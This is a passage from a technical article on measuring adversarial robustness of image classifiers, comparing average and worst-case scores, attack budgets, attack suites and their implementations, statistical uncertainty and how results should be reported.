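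The best average score on the leaderboard was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 means that the model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The worst-case score is also more lenient than its name suggests, because it is the minimum over separate attacks and does not count an image as wrong whenever any of the attacks succeeds on it.

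The average and worst-case rankings have different leaders. The network that Madaan and colleagues trained on three norms with extra images came first on average. A network trained only on L2 attacks with a million synthetic images came second, with an average of 65.44. The three models with the best worst-case scores came fourth, fifth and sixth on average. Two of them used perceptual training, and the third used no adversarial examples.

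Spatial attacks were the hardest to resist. The best average ratio any model reached was 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on stAdv. None of the 16 models had trained directly on spatial attacks, so these low scores mostly show how little robustness carried over from other training. They don't mean that spatial robustness is impossible to train, because the ratio allows for how well a specialised network does. None of the nine attack types has a pixel budget, so neither ranking covers attacks like Pixle.

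As Dai and colleagues trained a network for longer on perceptual attacks, its average score generally rose while its worst-case score fell. Elastic attacks caused the fall, since the worst score for every other attack type improved. Someone who used the average to decide when to stop training would have made the network steadily worse against its most damaging attack. Adding a million synthetic images also raised the average but left the worst-case score about the same.

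They report that the extra images produced an average of 69.14, 1.4 points higher than the best model on the leaderboard. The comparison isn't quite fair because, to save computation, they used weaker norm attacks in these experiments than on the leaderboard, and they warn elsewhere that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The weaker attacks could easily account for the lead.

### What has changed since 2023

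The benchmark's design has changed little. In December 2025, the MultiRobustBench website still described nine attack types at 20 strengths and the same two rankings. Researchers who use their own suites have taken two different approaches.

Researchers who study several norms usually report the union. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to adversarial training, gives accuracy under AutoAttack for L1, L2 and L-infinity separately and for their union. It reports the best union accuracy to date at two sets of budgets, with L-infinity limits of 2/255 and 8/255. Union accuracies can only be compared if they cover the same attacks at the same budgets.

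Researchers who train networks on many kinds of attack still tend to average their results across attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests networks with 21 attacks: three norm attacks and 18 others, such as fog, blur, elastic deformation and a perceptual attack. On CIFAR-10, each norm attack has a weight of 6 and each of the others a weight of 1, so the norm attacks make up half of the score. The paper's method, CAS, trains on one attack at a time and favours those that have recently improved robustness most. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four of the methods compared.

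| Training method | Norm attacks | Other attacks | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a fixed order | 53.95 | 48.51 | 51.23 |
| Attacks at random | 53.81 | 49.00 | 51.41 |
| PCGrad, all attacks at every step | 53.78 | 50.36 | 52.07 |
| CAS | 52.91 | 50.67 | 51.79 |

The weighted means are within a point of each other, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.40 over five runs. Their ranking depends on the weights because the fixed-order method is the best of the four against norm attacks and the worst against the others, while CAS is the reverse. If norm attacks made up slightly more than two thirds of the score instead of half, the fixed-order method would overtake CAS. The strongest argument for CAS is that it nearly matched PCGrad's result in about a twentieth of the training time.

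Wang and colleagues helpfully state their weights, so readers can redo the calculation with different ones. But their main results don't include a union or a minimum over the 21 attacks, so a network could have almost no accuracy under one of the 18 lightly weighted attacks and lose less than two points from its average.

### When the frequencies are known

An average is the right number when the frequency of each attack is known and doesn't depend on the model. Dai and colleagues include this case in their framework. If attack a makes up a share w_a of the attacked images, the expected accuracy is

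$$\sum_a w_a\, r_a, \qquad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

Suppose a company's records show that 90% of past attacks used noise, 8% moved pixels and 2% changed a few pixels sharply. Against the same mix, model A would classify 47.6% of the attacked images correctly and model B 34.3%. A is the better choice for this company, even though its lowest accuracy against any one type of attack is half of B's.

But attackers can adapt. Once they notice that A fails under Pixle, they will use Pixle more often, and A's accuracy will drop towards 10%. Past frequencies are a good guide only when the changes aren't adapted to the model, either because the attacker can't observe its errors or because nobody chooses the changes, as with weather and worn camera lenses.

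Wang and colleagues chose weights for this kind of setting. For a data set of house numbers photographed from the street, they gave snow, fog and blur six times the weight of the other attacks, to imitate the conditions that a self-driving car faces. This is reasonable, but they assumed the weights rather than measuring how often each condition occurs. The attacks also differ from real weather. In Kang and colleagues' snow attack, for instance, the attacker adjusts the snowflakes to cause an error, so even with perfect weather statistics, the weighted mean would underestimate accuracy on ordinary snowy days.

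### Floor effects

Averages can also distinguish networks that all fail in the worst case. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, a network with ordinary training, one trained only on stAdv and one trained only on recolouring all had a union accuracy of 0.0%, but their mean accuracies were 0.1%, 14.8% and 19.4% respectively. When a test is so hard that nearly every network scores close to zero, the differences between them disappear, which statisticians call a floor effect. MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking has the same problem, since its top three scores are 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47.

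The separate scores are again more useful than the mean, because they show that the second and third networks each resist the attack they trained on and little else. The means suggest only that the third network is a little more robust overall.

*Beyond Accuracy* describes a floor effect under a single strong test. It compared 326 ImageNet classifiers, most of them without adversarial training, on nine qualities such as accuracy, fairness across classes and robustness. Its main robustness score, measured with FGSM and PGD, averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Under AutoAttack, the average fell to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03.

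This distorted the overall ranking, which measures each quality in standard deviations from the average network. An adversarially trained network with an AutoAttack score of 0.65 is about 20 standard deviations above average, enough to outweigh almost any other quality. With AutoAttack in the formula, the top five networks were all adversarially trained. According to the study, different weights would have fixed this without a weaker test.

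Weaker attacks can hide large differences in robustness. In the study's own comparison, nineteen networks trained with a long modern recipe, but without adversarial examples, averaged 0.47 under FGSM and PGD, while eleven adversarially trained networks averaged 0.52. Under AutoAttack, the first group averaged 0.05 and the second 0.68. The weaker attacks spread the scores out, but much of the spread came from how hard the networks were to attack with FGSM and PGD.

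The two tests must differ in more than the strength of the search. AutoAttack left the adversarially trained networks with more accuracy than FGSM and PGD did, which should not happen at the same perturbation budget, so AutoAttack probably had a smaller one. If so, the collapse of the ordinary networks is even more striking, because AutoAttack fooled them on nearly all images with smaller changes.

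The study also combines the FGSM and PGD results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. This penalises a single low score more than an ordinary average does. For the invented models, it gives 24.7 for A and 27.6 for B, and it would give zero for Pang and colleagues' network. But the geometric mean doesn't correspond to any attacker's success rate, and an evaluator can still raise it by adding weak attacks.

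A better way to fix a floor effect is to keep the strong search and reduce the budget. Wang and colleagues did something similar for their 18 non-norm attacks, adjusting each budget until most of the accuracies on their starting CIFAR-10 network were between 20% and 60%. That leaves room for scores to rise or fall. But the budgets then depend on the network used to set them, so a mean of 51.79% at those budgets can't be compared with a mean from any other suite.

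## How should a suite of attacks be chosen and reported?

A suite of attacks should follow from the claim it tests. "This network is robust" gives an evaluator nothing to refute. "This network keeps most of its accuracy when an attacker who knows the defence changes each colour value by at most 8/255" tells the evaluator which images to search. From there, the work has six steps:

1. State the claim and its threat model before running any attack.
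2. For each family that the claim covers, run several attacks that search in different ways, at least one of them without gradients. For norm-bounded noise, AutoAttack is a ready-made set.
3. If the claim is general, add families that change the image in other ways, such as flow fields, rotations and changes to a fixed number of pixels.
4. Give each family a budget, or a range of budgets, that leaves the true label intact.
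5. Design at least one adaptive attack for the defence.
6. Check that every attack converged, and repair and rerun any that didn't.

Most of these steps appear in the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following it blindly. Some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every item, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not meet them all. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several real evaluations, so the checklist is more useful for finding mistakes than for certifying that there are none.

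According to the checklist, the attack that generated the training examples is a poor test, as the network trained against PGD₀ showed. The checklist also recommends an attack that makes its examples on a similar network, and one that uses only the predicted label, because a defence has fewer ways to disrupt the latter by accident. Spatial and sparse attacks often need new code, which can fail on any network. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest trying a new attack first on defences that others have already broken, or on a network built to be vulnerable.

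### Budgets that leave the label intact

A budget is too large if it lets the attacker change what the picture shows. The classifier would then be right to change its answer, but the test would count this as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this already happens to some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) looked for the opposite error, in which an image is altered so that people see a new class but the classifier keeps its old answer. In one set of these images, people agreed that the class had changed in 14 and that it hadn't in 74. On the images that had changed class, a network trained to resist perturbations gave the new label 38% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline network. Training against too large a perturbation budget can therefore teach a network to ignore changes that alter an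 image's class.

Visibility should set the perturbation budget only if the claim is about attacks that nobody notices. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that observers identified altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255, and suggests that such changes may be too obvious to count as successful attacks. For other robustness claims they can still count, because a visibly noisy picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat.

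An evaluator can test a budget by showing people the altered images without the originals and asking what they see. This is most useful for spatial and sparse attacks, which have no budget as widely accepted as 8/255.

### Why one budget can mislead

Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found that a network trained with TRADES was more accurate than one trained with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Testing at only one of these budgets would have missed the reversal.

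However, this crossing matters less than it seems, because at a budget of 0.15 many of the images probably no longer have a clear label. That budget is about 38/255, and Carlini and colleagues say that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable.

*Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, ranked networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under L-infinity all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. But only one pair of networks changed order under L-infinity at a budget above the usual one, so most of the L-infinity reordering probably happens at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images still strongly affects the ranking. The rankings at smaller budgets are useful to someone who expects mild attacks, but they don't overturn the usual ranking for anyone else.

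A curve of accuracy against budget shows all of this. It also shows two of the warning signs of a failed search: accuracy that rises with the budget and accuracy that never reaches zero. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* adds a second curve, of accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. If that curve is still falling at the end, the attack needed to run longer.

Minimum-norm attacks, which like FAB look for the error closest to the original image, give the whole curve in one run. If d_i is the smallest successful change found for image i, and zero for an image that the network already gets wrong, then

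$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,d_i > \varepsilon\,]$$

is the measured robust accuracy at budget ε. With several attacks, d_i is the smallest distance that any of them found, and the formula gives union robust accuracy at every budget at once.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

*Adversarial Frontiers* turns this into a method for choosing a suite. Its pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of APGD that lowers its budget after each success and raises it after each failure. It also contains repeated runs from random starting points and runs that target particular wrong classes.

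The method first runs the whole pool on 17 networks and records the smallest distance for each image. These distances give the lowest curve that the pool can produce, which the paper calls the attack frontier. It then scores a smaller suite by how close its curve comes to the frontier:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{suite}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{frontier}}}$$

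Here A is the area under a curve and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. A suite that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%.

The method starts with an empty suite. At each step, it either adds a new attack or extends one already chosen, picking the option that raises the average score most per extra query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The method produces suites of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each contains the one before, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend the same run later.

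The paper then compared these suites with AutoAttack on 13 networks that had not been used to choose them, with 1,000 images for each network. The table shows the results for the 12,000-query suites. A negative number in the last column means that accuracy was lower under the new suite than under AutoAttack.

| Norm | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual budget | Mean difference at the usual budget (points) |
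|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 |

The largest difference at the usual budget was on an ImageNet network under L2, where AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the new suite 15.5%.

The first column slightly favours the new suites. Each AutoAttack run gives a result at only one budget, so the paper ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve lies below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

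The new suites also use all their allotted queries on every image, because they measure a distance for each one. AutoAttack stops once it breaks an image, so under L-infinity its average ranged from 192 to 6,691 queries per image across the 13 networks. At the usual L-infinity budget, it therefore uses fewer queries than the 12,000-query suite, and it is also slightly stronger. Under L2, even the 4,000-query suite matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks. An evaluator who needs a curve, or who is testing L1 or L2, has good reason to switch to the new suites.

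The paper also suggests saving time by rejecting a new defence early if, for example, its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve. This is sensible for screening, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is less robust, because both curves are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the established one further.

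To rank defences without choosing a budget, the paper scores each network by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary network that matches the best tested network on each image. A network by Gowal and colleagues had the highest L-infinity score of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 87.7%, but scored 36.0% under L0. Zhong and Liu's sTRADES network had the highest L0 score, 72.2%, but scored 13.5% under L-infinity. This is a good reason to report each kind of change separately. The area itself is less useful, because it includes every budget up to the one at which the imaginary network fails on its last image. That budget is well beyond 8/255, so networks earn part of their score by keeping labels that may no longer fit.

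The pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks, and the paper acknowledges that this pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. The pool could also include black-box attacks, since the method needs only a distance for each image. Spatial and sparse attacks would still need separate curves, because a displacement of 0.3 pixels can't be measured on the same scale as a change to 20 pixels.

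### The same attack in different libraries

The optimality score comes from an earlier attack benchmark, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024). *AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. It ran each implementation on nine networks with at most 2,000 passes per image, and kept the best adversarial example found during the run, even if the attack would have returned a different image.

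The best attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 98.4% for L0, 93.2% for L1, 92.9% for L2 and 97.6% for L-infinity. None reached 100%, so each missed some smaller changes that another attack found. The choice of attack mattered most for L0, where PGD₀ scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10 and 39.2% on ImageNet, while the best attack, σ-zero, scored 98.4% and 99.8%.

The implementation could matter as much as the attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation and about 26% in the ART library. ART starts the search from five random points by default instead of one, so it reached the benchmark's limit on passes before trying smaller perturbation budgets. The low score is partly due to that limit, and an evaluator who tests one budget with no limit might see a much smaller gap between the two versions.

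On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original implementation of APGD scored 39.1% and the AdvLib implementation scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib's used the DLR loss. That difference may not fully explain the gap, since the two implementations did about equally well on CIFAR-10.

They also found bugs that make attacks crash, such as a version of DeepFool in Torchattacks that can fail while processing a batch of images. Evaluators can see a crash, but a poor default setting can go unnoticed because the attack still produces a plausible number.

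In a short follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to check an implementation carefully before relying on it. They add that weak tests could undermine certification, now that the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Neither work covers spatial attacks or Pixle, whose published versions differ at least as much. A report should therefore name the library and version behind each attack and list every setting.

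### Signs that an attack has failed

Some failures leave traces in the search itself. Pintor and colleagues turned six of them into automatic checks:

| Check | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty step with a smooth approximation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over random draws |
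| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete search | The last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | Attack the whole defence |
| Unlimited attack fails | The attack finds no error even without a budget | Change the loss |

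The first two checks come before the attack and need only a few images (Pintor and colleagues used ten). The next three come after the attack. The last is for attacks that still fail when the other five checks have revealed no problem.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to defences whose original tests were mostly flawed, and used the results to repair the attacks. The table shows the percentage of 100 images that six of the defences still classified correctly. For the JPEG defence, the first three attacks made their examples on a network without the compression step.

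| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeping only the k largest values | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random image transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Detector by Sotgiu and colleagues | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

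Neither version of APGD was reliable alone. Cross-entropy failed completely on defensive distillation, where DLR succeeded on every image. The results were nearly reversed on the detector by Yu and colleagues, where DLR left 68% accuracy. Only the last check raised an alarm for that DLR attack, on seven of the ten images it examined. Pintor and colleagues stress that a stronger attack may still exist even when no check raises an alarm.

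The checks work for any gradient-based attack, including stAdv, whatever kind of change it makes. Most of them don't apply to random searches such as Square Attack and Pixle. For those, an evaluator can allow more queries or several new random starts and see whether the attack succeeds on more images. With Pixle, the evaluator also has to hold the number of pixels fixed.

### Keeping the cost down

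Running each attack only on the surviving images, as AutoAttack does, saves the most when fast, effective attacks come first. If attack j takes c_j passes and a share s_{j−1} of the images is left when its turn comes, the average cost per image is

$$\sum_j c_j\, s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = 1$$

Suppose one attack takes 200 passes per image and fails on 50% of the images, while another takes 5,000 passes and fails on 40%. If the suite skips images it has already broken, running the fast attack first takes an average of 2,700 passes per image, compared with 5,080 when the slow one runs first.

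Skipping images that an earlier attack has broken saves computation but loses information. If a sparse attack breaks most of the images and the spatial attack then runs only on the rest, the results don't measure the network's robustness to spatial changes on the full set. An evaluator who wants a union for each family should skip broken images only within a family and start each new family with the full set. Even within a family, skipping hides whether a black-box attack did better than the white-box ones, so it is worth running every attack on every image in a small random sample.

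During development, a weaker attack is often enough. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40-step PGD to compare most of their networks, since it needs far less computation than AutoAttack and tends to leave accuracy only about one point higher. They used AutoAttack for the final scores.

### How many images?

Testing fewer images also saves time, but it makes the result less certain. If a share p of N randomly chosen images survives, the standard error is

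$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 5 percentage points for 100 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. Many differences between leading methods are smaller than 1.6 points.

Comparisons are more precise when both networks face the same images. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images survive on network A and 480 on network B, with 60 surviving only on A and 40 only on B. Writing b and c for those last two counts, the standard error of the difference is

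$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}$$

or 1.0 point. With two separate samples it would be 2.2 points. The two-point lead is about twice the standard error in the first case and less than the standard error in the second. The calculation needs the result for each image, which is another reason to save those records.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), a study of how researchers compare classifiers, recommends that benchmarks report confidence intervals and measure how stable their rankings are. One way to measure stability is to resample the tested images many times and count how often the ranking changes.

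The standard error covers only the choice of images. It makes no allowance for adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

### A model results table

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks not adapted to the defence. They also ask researchers to release their code and trained network, and to compare new defences with the lowest accuracy measured on earlier ones. Publishing the altered images also lets others check that each one stays within its budget.

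The table below shows invented results for a CIFAR-10 network, with every attack run on the same 1,000 images. Accuracies are percentages of all 1,000 images, and the standard errors of the unions are in percentage points.

| Family and budget | Attack | Settings | Accuracy | Family union | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered images | – | 88.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Noise, L-infinity, 8/255 | AutoAttack | Standard version | 55.9 | | |
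| | Adaptive PGD | Loss fitted to the defence, 1,000 steps, 10 starts | 54.8 | 54.1 | 1.6 |
| Flow field, at most 0.3 pixels | stAdv, capped | 200 steps, 10 starts | 43.2 | | |
| | Random search | 10,000 queries | 47.5 | 41.0 | 1.6 |
| Rotation up to 30°, shift up to 3 pixels | Grid | 775 combinations | 38.6 | 38.6 | 1.5 |
| Any colours, at most 20 pixels | GRS | 10,000 steps, 2 starts | 12.4 | | |
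| | Two 3-by-3 patches | 10,000 queries | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.9 |
| **Union of all families** | All of the above | – | – | **6.3** | 0.8 |
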